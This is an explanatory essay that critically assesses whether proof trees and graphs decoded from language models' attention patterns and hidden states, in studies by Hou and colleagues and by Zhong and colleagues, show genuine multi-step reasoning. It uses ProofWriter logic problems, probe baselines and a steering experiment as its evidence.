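# When a decoded proof tree does not show that a language model reasoned

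## Premise graphs, proof trees and probes

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Given a few facts, a few rules and a question in plain English, many of them return the right answer, but the answer alone doesn't show how they reached it. To find out, some researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, on the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. They use the probes to recover a proof tree, which contains the premises that settle the question, in the order in which a proof combines them. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) took such trees as a sign that the model works through the problem in steps. The objection is that the prompt already states the facts and rules that make up the tree, so a probe could find it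 in a model that never drew a conclusion.

### A small logic problem

Consider this prompt:

> Anne is red. Red people are kind. Kind people are smart. Big people are quiet. Is Anne smart?

The first sentence is a fact and the next three are rules. All four are premises, meaning facts or rules that the prompt states outright. Each rule has a condition, such as being red, and a conclusion, such as being kind.

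The premise graph has a node for every premise, and an edge joins two nodes when the conclusion of one premise matches a condition of the other. "Anne is red" is joined to "Red people are kind" because the fact meets the rule's condition. "Red people are kind" is joined to "Kind people are smart" in the same way. "Big people are quiet" has no edges because no premise has "big" as its conclusion and no rule has "quiet" as a condition. A reader could draw all four nodes and both edges by matching words, without working out anything about Anne.

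The proof tree is the part of this graph that yields the answer, together with the conclusions reached on the way:

- "Anne is red" (stated) and "Red people are kind" (stated) give "Anne is kind" (derived).
- "Anne is kind" (derived) and "Kind people are smart" (stated) give "Anne is smart" (derived).

A derived fact follows from the premises but is not one of them. For example, "Anne is kind" appears nowhere in the prompt. The question mentions Anne and smartness together, but it doesn't state that she is smart. Without the two derived facts, the proof tree has only three premises and two edges, all of which are already in the premise graph.

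A derivation here is a computation in which the model works out derived facts and uses them to reach later ones. For example, the model would have to compute some equivalent of "Anne is kind" and use that to reach "Anne is smart".

### ProofWriter

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides a large collection of such problems, which later probing studies used. Each item has a theory (the facts and rules), a query to judge, the correct answer and all proofs of that answer, if there are any. The main sets hold about 100,000 questions each and differ in the length of their longest proof, which ranges from zero steps, where the answer is simply looked up, to five. In the five-step set, a theory has about ten derived facts on average, and some questions have more than 3,000 proofs.

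Tafjord and colleagues define a proof as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. The nodes are facts and rules. Arrows run from facts to the rules whose conditions they help satisfy, and from rules to the facts that follow.

The proofs are often more complex than Anne's. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) includes an item with 14 facts, nine rules and the query "Fiona is nice". One of the facts is that Fiona is cold. Cold people are green, so Fiona is green. Green people are young, people who are both green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. "Fiona is green" is used in three of these steps, so the proof needs a graph with shared nodes. The proof uses six of the 23 premises and adds five derived facts.

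ProofWriter builds on RuleTaker, a dataset introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020). The RuleTaker program draws up to 16 facts and up to nine rules at random in logical notation, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and records the proofs. It then picks questions and uses templates to turn everything into English sentences such as "Big people are rough". Because the program computes each proof from the facts and rules alone, a label that a probing study takes from such a proof depends only on the prompt, not on anything a language model did.

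Clark and colleagues trained a language model on these problems and reached 99% accuracy, but left open whether the model was "reasoning" and what that would mean for a neural network. Tafjord and colleagues came closer to making the derivation observable. One version of their system wrote a whole proof at once, and they warned that such a proof might not reflect steps the model would actually take. A second version drew one single-step conclusion at a time, adding each to the theory as a new sentence, until nothing more followed, so the model had taken every step in its proofs. Both versions were trained on the problem sets that go up to three steps. On five-step questions, with unprovable statements counted as false, the step-by-step version gave a correct proof 88% of the time, and the whole-proof version did so 27% of the time. The step-by-step version writes out the facts it derives,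 whereas probing studies look for derived facts that stay inside the model.

### Hidden states and attention patterns

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Apart from some rescaling, each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to a token's vector (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state.

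An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector and a key vector from the hidden state, and compares every query with every key:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of each query and key, and M is a mask that blocks later tokens. The softmax function turns each row of the result into positive weights that sum to one. The table A shows how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. Every head in every layer has its own such table, called its attention pattern.

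In the running example, "Anne is red" comes first, so the mask keeps information about the rules out of its tokens' hidden states at every layer. The tokens of "Kind people are smart" can attend to the two sentences before them. Only the last token of the prompt can attend to the whole problem, and the model predicts its answer from that token's final hidden state.

Attention weights determine where a head reads from but not what it carries over, which depends on separate learned matrices. Suppose the word "kind" in the third sentence puts most of its weight on "kind" in the second. The attention pattern links the two rules, but the head could have carried over either a conclusion about Anne or only the fact that the word recurs.

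### How researchers train and test a probe

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model computes millions of attention weights for a 100-token prompt, far too many to interpret by eye. A probe uses these weights, or the model's hidden states, to answer one question. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. The researcher runs a trained model on a set of prompts, each labeled for the property of interest, and saves the model's internal values without changing the model. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved values and tests it on examples it did not see in training.

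For proof structure, the label might be whether two statements are neighbours in the proof. Zhong and colleagues get a vector for a statement by placing its text after the full theory, running the model and averaging the hidden states of the statement's tokens. Their neighbour probe takes two such vectors, computes the absolute difference in each coordinate, multiplies the differences by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability. In the running example, the vectors for "Anne is red" and "Anne is kind" should give a high probability. To get a vector for the derived fact "Anne is kind", the researchers supply that sentence to the model, so the model does not have to produce it.

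A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov lists several baselines to compare it with: always guessing the most common label, a probe on simpler word vectors, or a probe on a network with random weights. The probe on the random network often does better than expected, because even random features preserve a good deal of information about the input. Because a probe can also memorise, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels for the same words. They define selectivity as the gap between the probe's score on the real task and its score on the random labels. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A proof spans several sentences, so this best-known control for probes does not carry over directly.

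The choice of label can change a probe's result as much as the choice of model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62% to 75% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 99% when the label was whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A poor score may only mean that the researcher labelled the information in the wrong form.

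Probing of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it produced a rich catalogue of information present in language models. They add that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

### One changed word

Replace "Anne is red" with "Anne is tall":

> Anne is tall. Red people are kind. Kind people are smart. Big people are quiet. Is Anne smart?

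All three rules are still there, and "Red people are kind" still links to "Kind people are smart", but nothing follows about whether Anne is smart. ProofWriter has two conventions for such a case. Under a closed-world assumption, whatever the theory does not support counts as false, so the answer is "false". Under an open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown". Either way, the item has no proof that Anne is smart. Because the rules only need a fact to apply to, adding "Anne is red" or "Anne is kind" would restore a proof.

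Suppose a probe detects, for both prompts, a link between the rule about red people and the rule about kind people. It is correct both times, because both premise graphs have that edge, but the edge is part of a proof only in the first prompt. The probe could detect the link if the model had concluded that Anne is kind or if it had only registered the word "kind" in two places, so detecting the link doesn't show which of these happened.

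However, the edit also removes one edge, the match between the fact and the first rule, and a probe could detect the missing match even if the model derived nothing. Stricter variants keep every edge but still change what follows from the premises.

### Four claims

A successful probe might support any of these claims about a model:

1. The structure is decodable: a probe can predict it from the model's internals.
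2. The model computed something beyond the text, which an encoding of the prompt's words and their arrangement would lack.
3. The model uses the structure, so that changing it inside the model changes the response.
4. The model derived conclusions along the structure, working out "Anne is kind" and using it to reach "Anne is smart".

Researchers on both sides agree that the structure can be decoded. They disagree about which of the other claims the evidence supports. Even Zhong and colleagues, who argue for reasoning, ask whether the structure takes part in the model's reasoning or is "merely passively decodable".

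A derivation would involve computing something new and using it, but neither shows that a derivation took place, and neither implies the other. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order. The models had to compute the number of open brackets at each point, called the depth, because the text does not state it. A probe could read depth from the hidden states fairly well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value in the harder versions of the task). When the researchers deleted the directions that the probe relied on, accuracy on distant bracket pairs did not drop. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut that accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. Further tests showed that the same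 hidden-state directions helped determine where attention should go, so whether information appears unused can depend on where in the network a researcher intervenes.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that held the objects, but replacing those hidden states with ones from another image changed the model's answer. A weak probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use the information.

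An experiment can show that a model uses a link between premises without showing that it derives its answer from them. Suppose that blocking the link between "Red people are kind" and "Kind people are smart" changes a model's answer from "yes" to "no". The model evidently depended on the link. It may have needed the link to work out that Anne is smart, or it may have learned in training that the answer is usually "yes" when a prompt contains a connected chain of rules. In the second case, it would also answer "yes" if the prompt said that Anne was tall instead of red.

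## Proof trees recovered from attention as evidence of reasoning

Hou and colleagues introduced the idea of recovering a proof tree from a model's attention patterns in October 2023 and presented it that December at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They wanted to know whether language models answer reasoning questions by "cheating" with answers memorised in training or by working through the steps. They assumed that if a model works through the steps, its attention should contain something like the correct tree. They found such trees for most examples in two models, GPT-2 and LLaMA, and concluded that the models often work through the steps internally.

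Both models are several generations out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, still repeats the inference. It cites the study as showing that "models often perform procedural reasoning layer by layer", and adds no reservation about the method.

A model could pick out the right premises because they share words with the question, without recalling a memorised answer or working through a proof. Because of this possibility, which the original research question left out, evidence against memorisation is not by itself evidence that a model reasoned.

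### How MechanisticProbe works

MechanisticProbe, the method Hou and colleagues developed, first reduces the attention weights to a manageable number. For GPT-2, the researchers kept only the weights from the last token, where the model predicts its answer, and averaged them over all heads in each layer. This left one value per layer for each item in the prompt.

LLaMA needed more steps because the statements and questions in its input span several tokens. For each token of a statement, the researchers took the largest attention weight from any token of the question, then averaged over heads and over the statement's tokens. They also dropped layers whose attention they could remove with little loss of accuracy. In the main ProofWriter experiment they dropped 13 of 32, which left 19 numbers for each statement, one for each remaining layer.

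From these numbers, the probe makes two predictions. It predicts whether a statement is useful, meaning part of the proof tree, and it predicts the height of each useful statement in that tree. Leaves have height 0. In symbols,

P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A)

where A is the simplified attention, V is the set of useful statements and G is the whole tree.

The classifier is a nearest-neighbour method, which has no weights to train. It labels a statement by a vote among the labelled statements with the most similar numbers. The code that Hou and colleagues released, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), uses eight neighbours and counts closer ones more heavily. The researchers chose a simple classifier so that the probe would not learn the reasoning task itself.

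The probe infers each statement's height in the tree from how strongly the question attends to it at each layer. It doesn't use attention between premises, so it doesn't detect any edge of the tree directly. The heights are enough to reconstruct the tree only because the researchers restricted the study to trees with a single node at every height above zero.

They measured each prediction with a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. They then compared the result with the same score for a model of the same design with random weights:

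S_P1 = [F1(V | A) − F1(V | A_rand)] / [1 − F1(V | A_rand)]

S_P2 = [F1(G | V, A) − F1(G | V, A_rand)] / [1 − F1(G | V, A_rand)]

S_P1 is the usefulness score and S_P2 is the height score. Zero means no better than the random model, and 1 (or 100 as a percentage) means perfect. For example, on ProofWriter problems with four statements, the F1 score for usefulness was 79.2 with LLaMA's attention and 62.4 with the random model's. LLaMA's F1 score was about 17 points higher, out of a possible 37.6, which gives a usefulness score of 44.8.

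### Finding the k-th smallest number

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to return the k-th smallest number in a list of 16. They trained a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8, so the prompt needed no question. The proof tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the k-th smallest as its root.

The fine-tuned copies answered correctly 91% to 99.6% of the time. Their usefulness scores ranged from 76.6 to 93.7, and their height scores from 88.2 to 98.1. GPT-2 without fine-tuning had usefulness scores of 5.9 to 25.9 and never gave the right answer. Its low scores are unsurprising, since a bare list of numbers doesn't indicate which one to return.

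The layer-by-layer scores also fit a two-stage process. The usefulness score was already high in the early layers, but the height score became high only at layer 10 of 12. In a harder version with 64 numbers and k up to 32, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15%. The usefulness score stayed above 30 throughout, but the height score dropped to zero at around k = 20. Hou and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-2 narrows the list to the k smallest numbers and then picks one of them, and that the picking fails before the narrowing does.

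The paper's best evidence is attention that follows the rank of the numbers in a list. The list doesn't include the proof tree, and the order of the numbers doesn't show which are smallest, so this attention must depend on something the model learned about their sizes.

The researchers checked whether GPT-2 uses this attention by removing heads and measuring accuracy. They looked for heads that concentrate on numbers of a particular rank or on a particular position in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank lowered accuracy sharply, but removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference.

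GPT-2 therefore needs heads that attend to numbers by size. But the pruning doesn't test the tree separately. A head that attends only to the k-th smallest number also selects by size, and the model might need that head to copy out the answer, regardless of how it found it. A more specific test would be to disturb attention to only the smaller numbers and check whether the model then picks the wrong root.

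### Logic questions from ProofWriter

The ProofWriter prompts include the facts and rules that make up their proof trees. Hou and colleagues gave LLaMA four solved examples, followed by a set of facts and rules and a statement to judge true or false. LLaMA's accuracy depended heavily on the number of examples, and was only about 50% with none or with eight. They also tested a fine-tuned LLaMA, which was right every time.

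The results below are for problems that take one rule to solve. All figures are percentages.

| Statements in the prompt | Accuracy, four examples | Usefulness score, four examples | Height score, four examples | Usefulness score, fine-tuned | Height score, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 83.8 | 40.1 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 77.6 | 32.7 | 93.5 |
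| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 77.9 | 21.1 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 80.0 | 15.8 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 94.4 |

As the prompts grew from four statements to 24, the usefulness score of LLaMA with four examples fell by almost four-fifths, but its accuracy fell by only nine points. The fine-tuned model's usefulness score fell from 48.1 to 17.3, while its accuracy stayed at 100%. On the longest prompts, one can barely tell from the simplified attention which premises belong to the proof, yet the models still answer most or all of the questions correctly.

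One explanation is that the models select the right premises but the probe does not detect this. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over heads can hide what individual heads do, and it could easily hide a few specialised heads. The other explanation is that the models find many answers without the full proof.

The choice of questions does not rule out the second explanation. The code in *MechanisticProbe* discards every question without a proof and every proof that depends on a statement being absent from the theory, so the sample has no prompts like the one in which Anne is tall instead of red. The answer is "false" only when the question contradicts something provable, such as "Anne is not kind" when the premises prove that she is. A model could often get such questions right without checking whether Anne is red, by finding a rule about kindness and checking whether the question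 contains a "not" that the rule lacks.

The mismatch was reversed on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions for middle-school students. LLaMA's usefulness scores were 96 to 97, but it answered only 55% to 56% of the questions correctly. The height scores were lower, at 53 to 62, and are hard to interpret because the released code puts the premises and the annotated intermediate conclusions in the prompt, leaving out only the final answer. A probe can place those conclusions correctly in the tree even if the model would never have reached them by itself.

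### Trees with one fact and one rule

Hou and colleagues kept only ProofWriter questions whose trees have a depth of at most one, which make up 70% of the data. They left out deeper questions because a model could solve them in different ways that give different trees, and they had no way to know which way LLaMA uses. In their example, Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white, so Erin is white. A model could first conclude that Erin is rough, or it could combine the two rules into "cold people are white" and apply that to Erin.

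The restriction avoids this ambiguity, but it also removes the cases that matter most. A typical tree of depth one consists of "Anne is red" and "Red people are kind", and the question is whether Anne is kind. The only derived fact is the answer, so the model has no intermediate conclusion to work out and use in a later step. Recovering such a tree therefore cannot show a derivation, however accurate the probe is.

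It also changes what the height score measures. In such a tree, the fact is the leaf, at height 0, and the rule is at height 1, so the probe only has to tell a useful fact from a useful rule. Either wording or order is enough to distinguish them. Facts look like "Erin is cold" and rules like "If someone is cold then they are rough", and the code for the probing experiment places all the facts before all the rules. A height score of 80 may mean only that attention from the question differs between the short plain sentences at the start and the longer conditional ones after them.

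Height doesn't always match sentence type in the released code. When a rule needs two facts, the code keeps only the first link, so the second fact appears to receive the same label as the rule. This would make the labels noisier, but they still wouldn't measure intermediate conclusions.

On the smallest prompts, which contain only one fact and one rule, the random model's raw score for predicting height was already perfect. A network with random weights hasn't learned any logic, so something about the input must have been enough to predict height. In this case, the formula for the height score divides zero by zero, although Hou and colleagues list the result as 100.

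Hou and colleagues found a layer order here too. LLaMA's usefulness score levelled off at layer 2, while its height score kept rising until the middle layers. When they traced the two kinds of useful statement separately, the probe could pick out the facts by layer 2 but the rules only in the middle layers. They took this to mean that the model builds its tree from the leaves up. But a fact and a question both name Erin, and the layer order could also arise because a model matches a name in earlier layers than it matches a property inside a longer sentence.

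### What beating a random model rules out

The comparison with random weights was meant to control for what a probe could find without a trained model, but it doesn't control for word matching learned in training. If a head's query and key matrices are random and independent of each other, the head gives no systematic extra weight to a repeated word. A trained model can learn to link the "kind" in a question to the "kind" in a rule, which could raise its probe score above the baseline without any deduction.

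The height results give a measure of how much the baseline misses. Anyone can tell a ProofWriter fact from a rule by its wording, yet with four or more statements the random model's F1 scores for height were only 44 to 55. The difference between those scores and LLaMA's 88 to 97 therefore includes information that was available in the text all along. (The baseline also differs from a control task in the sense of Hewitt and Liang, which changes the labels and keeps the trained model.)

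The comparison has a smaller problem. In the released code, the random model receives each problem without the four solved examples that LLaMA receives. For the random model, the code also averages over the question's tokens instead of taking the maximum, and uses all 32 layers instead of 19. The two sets of attention values thus differ in more than whether the weights were trained, and the published scores don't separate these effects.

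### The link to accuracy and robustness

Hou and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They pruned GPT-2 because a model might encode information by accident and never use it. They didn't repeat the pruning on ProofWriter. For LLaMA they relied on correlations instead, arguing that the scores should not rise and fall with the model's performance if the tree were irrelevant to the answer.

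They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 questions each and calculated LLaMA's accuracy and both probing scores for every sample. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the usefulness score. The two probing scores were almost uncorrelated with each other.

The figure of 0.71 supports their view, because it means that the attention patterns behind the height score vary with something that matters for the answer. That something need not be a derivation, though. If LLaMA represents facts and rules more distinctly in some prompts, it may also find the relevant words more easily, which would raise both accuracy and the height score. Differences in difficulty between the samples could have the same effect. Prompt length is an obvious candidate, since accuracy and the height score both fall as prompts grow from four to 16 statements. But it probably isn't the full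 explanation, because the usefulness score falls even more with length and has a much weaker correlation with accuracy.

The contrast between the two correlations is a problem for the claim. The usefulness score depends on which premises the answer requires, so it is closer to the content of the proof than the height score, which can come largely from distinguishing facts from rules. If LLaMA's success depended on following the tree, selecting the right premises should also matter, although the averaged attention may be too crude to show this.

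In the robustness test, Hou and colleagues negated one useless statement per prompt by writing "That … is false" around it. LLaMA's accuracy fell by around ten points when the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about four points when the score was high. They concluded that a model's predictions are more reliable when it encodes the correct tree.

The released code for this result appears always to negate the first sentence of the prompt, even when the proof needs that sentence. The check that should exclude such sentences searches for their text in a proof made up of labels such as "triple1", so it appears never to find a match. If the published figures came from this code, some of the edits removed a fact that the proof needs, and LLaMA would lose points for changing an answer that should have changed. Even a correctly run version would only show that some prompts are easier to disturb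 than others, since the researchers did not alter the attention patterns.

### Later assessments

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, accepted that the study had found trees resembling the correct reasoning process. But they cautioned that the tasks were simple and synthetic, and that it was unclear whether the finding would hold for unusual inputs or more complex problems. This criticism is milder than the one about the prompt, which applies even to the tasks the researchers studied.

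Elsewhere in their survey, however, Pan and colleagues report that models often rely on surface patterns that mimic reasoning. In one arithmetic study, models did well on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. The survey doesn't apply this concern to the recovered trees, although every ProofWriter prompt in the probing experiment had the same order of facts and rules.

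A year later, *A Implies B* (2024) supplied the missing intervention for stated rules. It tests Mistral and Gemma models on small problems such as this one: A or B implies C, D implies E, A is true, B is false, D is true, what is the truth value of C? The researchers avoided ProofWriter because its wording varies too much for systematic changes. They replaced the activations of individual attention heads with those from a run with a different question, and checked whether the model moved towards the answer to that other question.

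The researchers identified 13 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that work in four groups. One group finds the relevant rule, another passes it on, a third processes the facts and the fourth selects the answer. With these heads running normally and all others fixed to their activations from the other question, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right answer over the alternative. Removing any one group from the set eliminated most or all of that preference. The heads' attention patterns fit their supposed roles, but the researchers treat those patterns only as "correlational evidence" and base their conclusions on the activation swaps.

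This supports a structured process much better than a probing score does. The model has to do more than match letters, because A and B both appear in the rule and it must pick the true one. Still, the problems need only one rule, and the researchers studied the model just before it wrote the first word of its proof. That word names a fact already stated in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show the model working out an intermediate conclusion and building on it.

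*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to newer models, including Qwen3, and to problems with different numbers of steps. The researchers found distinct phases of processing and specialised attention heads across the models. Their interventions on the feed-forward blocks show when those blocks matter but not what they compute, so it is unclear whether the blocks store the truth of a fact or apply a rule to it. Their claims cover only successful reasoning.

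Probing has moved from attention patterns to hidden states. *H-Probes* (2026) used probes to recover depth and distance in a tree of reasoning steps from the hidden states of models solving GSM8K maths problems. The probes did better than with shuffled data. On GSM8K, the effects of deleting the relevant directions suggested that they play a causal role, but on HiBench, a second set of tasks, the effects were mixed.

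## Proof graphs recovered from hidden states as evidence of reasoning

Zhong and colleagues make the most developed case that language models reason along a proof. Hou and colleagues had limited their logic questions to trees with one fact and one rule. Zhong's team probed for whole graphs up to five steps deep, with shared nodes and several derived facts. In the first version, posted in January 2026 as *From Chains to DAGs*, they acknowledged that decoding a graph doesn't show that a model uses it. By October they had added an experiment in which they pushed a model's hidden states towards the correct graph, and the model then solved more problems. They also changed the title to *LLMs Think with DAGs*.

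### Depth, distance and adjacency

The nodes of these graphs are the stated and derived facts in a ProofWriter proof. Rules appear only as edges, which run from the facts that meet a rule's conditions to the fact that follows. The proof that Fiona is nice has six nodes, one for the stated fact that she is cold and one for each of the five derived facts.

The researchers probed for three properties of the graph. The first is depth, a node's place between the starting facts and the final conclusion. If L(v) is the number of edges on the longest path from node v to the final conclusion, then

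depth(v) = max L − L(v)

where max L is the largest value of L in the graph. "Fiona is cold" has depth 0, "Fiona is green" has depth 1 and "Fiona is nice" has depth 5. The definition uses the longest path because of cases like "Fiona is green". It has an edge straight to "Fiona is nice", but the rule behind that edge also requires her to be red, and it takes three more steps to establish that.

The distance from one node to another is the number of edges on the longest path between them, and is undefined if there is no path. Two nodes are adjacent if an edge joins them.

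Each property has its own probe:

- depth score of v = wᵀz_v
- predicted distance between u and v = wᵀ|z_u − z_v|
- probability that u and v are adjacent = σ(wᵀ|z_u − z_v|)

Here z_v is the average hidden state over the text of node v at one layer, each probe learns its own list of weights w, and σ converts a number into a probability. The depth probe trains on pairs in which u is one level deeper than v. Its loss, log(1 + e^−(s_u − s_v)), is small when the score s_u is well above s_v. A probe with a single list of weights can hardly work out a proof, which largely rules out the worry that the reasoning happens in the probes.

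In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, all three properties became easier to decode through the early layers, peaked around layer 22, and then became slightly harder to decode. The graph for one test problem had six edges. The reconstruction from layer 8 included up to four of them along with many wrong edges, while the one from layer 22 included five and few wrong edges.

Earlier layers were best for placing shallow nodes, and later layers for placing deep ones. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model builds the graph step by step. They found the same rise and decline in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and in four models from other families.

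The rules in Fiona's problem make the result harder to explain by simple word matching. Some of them lead backwards, from being nice to being smart and from being nice to being green, so the rules alone don't settle whether being green comes before or after being nice. The order depends on the starting fact that Fiona is cold. A model could still recover the order by starting from that fact and matching words from one rule to the next, without representing any of the conclusions as true of her. Longer chains might need more layers in that case too.

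### What the researchers supply

The researchers run the model on the theory and one node's text at a time, so the statements can't attend to one another and each vector has to carry information about its own node's place in the graph. But they supply the derived facts as well as the stated ones, so the model never has to produce them.

All the nodes come from the correct proof, so the probe only has to arrange them. It doesn't have to reject the 13 stated facts that are irrelevant to whether Fiona is nice, or any conclusions about Dave, Erin and Gary. Selecting the relevant premises was the part that Hou and colleagues' probe did badly on long prompts.

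The input for this main experiment doesn't include the question either. The model reads the theory and one statement, and nothing in that text identifies "Fiona is nice" as the conclusion to be proved. The probes may show how a model relates a statement to a set of rules, but they can't show how it reaches an answer, because it isn't answering a question.

The three properties also overlap a great deal. The distance between two connected nodes can't exceed the difference in their depths, and in Fiona's proof the two are always equal. Depth reveals much of adjacency as well, as the researchers' counts for the test set show:

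| Difference in depth | Pairs of nodes | Adjacent pairs | Share adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% |

A rule that knows only the depth of each node, and calls two nodes adjacent whenever their depths differ by one, would be right for 90% of the pairs in the table and reach an F1 score of 0.86. A probe would do worse because it has to estimate depth, but its success on adjacency still adds little evidence beyond its success on depth.

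The most informative edges are those that skip a level, such as the one from "Fiona is green" to "Fiona is nice". They make up 18% of the total. Zhong and colleagues examine them separately, but they rescale the scores for each depth difference to run from 0 to 1. The curves therefore show at which layer the probe does best on these edges, but not how well it does.

### What the three baselines exclude

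The researchers compared their probes with three baselines, and the probes clearly beat all of them.

The first baseline gives the model a node's text without the theory. Some properties might tend to come late in ProofWriter proofs, so a probe could predict the depth of "Fiona is nice" from the word "nice" alone. This baseline scores poorly, so such word associations are not the main explanation for the probe's results. However, removing the theory also removes the rules, and therefore the graph. Any representation that preserves the rules could beat this baseline, so the comparison shows that the model encoded information from the theory, but not how it used that information.

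The second baseline replaced the hidden states with features based only on word frequencies. Its near-chance scores rule out that the vocabulary of a problem gives away the graph. But "Green people are young" and "Young people are green" have the same word frequencies, and the direction of such rules determines the order of a proof. The baseline therefore doesn't test whether a representation of the words in their original order would be enough to recover the graph.

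The third control used shuffled depth and distance labels. The scores collapsed, which rules out the possibility that the probe had memorised its training data or that the scoring method rewarded any output. The result does not show where the information in the hidden states comes from.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the recovered structure "cannot be explained by shallow textual features or label artifacts". The claim about label artifacts is well supported, but the claim about shallow textual features goes too far, because none of the three baselines tests a feature that depends on both the theory and the node. For example, "Fiona is cold" is the only one of the six statements that appears word for word in the theory. A model that detects repeated sentences would help a probe put this statement first. The first baseline removes this cue along with the theory, and word frequencies don't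 capture it.

The first two baselines did slightly better on the GSM8K maths problems than on ProofWriter, but the main probes still beat them. GSM8K has no annotated proofs, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, extract a graph from each question and its worked solution. One problem says that Ernesto is 11 and that in three years Jayden will be half his age. The nodes in its graph include "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old", a result that doesn't appear in the question, but the researchers again supplied the sentence, including the number 14.

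### Correct and incorrect answers

If a model reasons along the proof graph, the graph should be easier to decode when the model succeeds. In the January experiment, Qwen3-14B answered 804 test questions correctly and 230 incorrectly, and ran out of space before answering another 862. Depth was easier to decode for the questions it got right, although the groups overlapped considerably.

This link is weaker than it looks because the probes read only the theory and the added statements, not the text the model generated. A right and a wrong attempt at the same question would get the same score, so the score reflects the question more than the attempt. A theory with few distracting rules, for example, might be easier for both the probe and the model.

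The October version examines the reasoning more directly. The researchers stopped the model at fixed points, from before the first generated word up to 8,192 tokens, and measured how well they could reconstruct the graph at each point. As generation continued, recovery began to differ between correct and incorrect generations, and it tended to improve before accuracy did. They found a noisier version of the same pattern on GSM8K and on TACO, a set of programming problems.

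The researchers read the hidden states in two ways. One method added the text of each node after whatever the model had written so far, and the other used the places where the model itself mentioned a node. The second method addresses the objection that the researchers supply the conclusions, since it relies on derived facts that the model wrote. But once the model has written "Fiona is green, so she is young", the text contains both the conclusion and the order of the steps, and a probe could decode them from an encoding of that text. Correct answers tend to follow correct written steps, so graph recovery would differ between right and wrong answers even if the hidden states only recorded the written text.

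*Why2Speak* (2026) identifies the same problem in another setting, where researchers probed for a model's decision while it wrote out its reasoning. Over the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), about the same as a baseline that used only the text. At the very end, the AUROC rose to 0.976, but the paper warns that hidden states at that stage may contain information copied from the written explanation.

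Before generation, probes did about equally well on four 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with different training, including one with no instruction training and one trained specifically to reason. During generation, 4-billion-parameter models with higher final accuracy also had higher recovery scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that later training mostly affects how models produce text, while their internal structure comes from pretraining. If so, much of the difference during generation may come from what the models write. Measurements taken before the first generated token avoid this problem, so claims about unwritten derivations should rely on them.

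### Steering a model towards the correct graph

The steering experiment is the strongest part of the case because it changes the hidden states and observes what the model does next. The researchers let Qwen3-4B write part of its reasoning and located the statements in it that matched nodes of the correct proof. They then adjusted the hidden states of those statements at layer 21 so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph. If H holds the selected hidden states and g is the gradient of the three probes' combined error with respect to H, the adjustment is

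Δ = −ε · ‖H‖ · g / ‖g‖

The minus sign moves the states in the direction that reduces the error, and ε limits the change to a set fraction of the size of H. The researchers recomputed everything downstream of the change and let the model continue writing.

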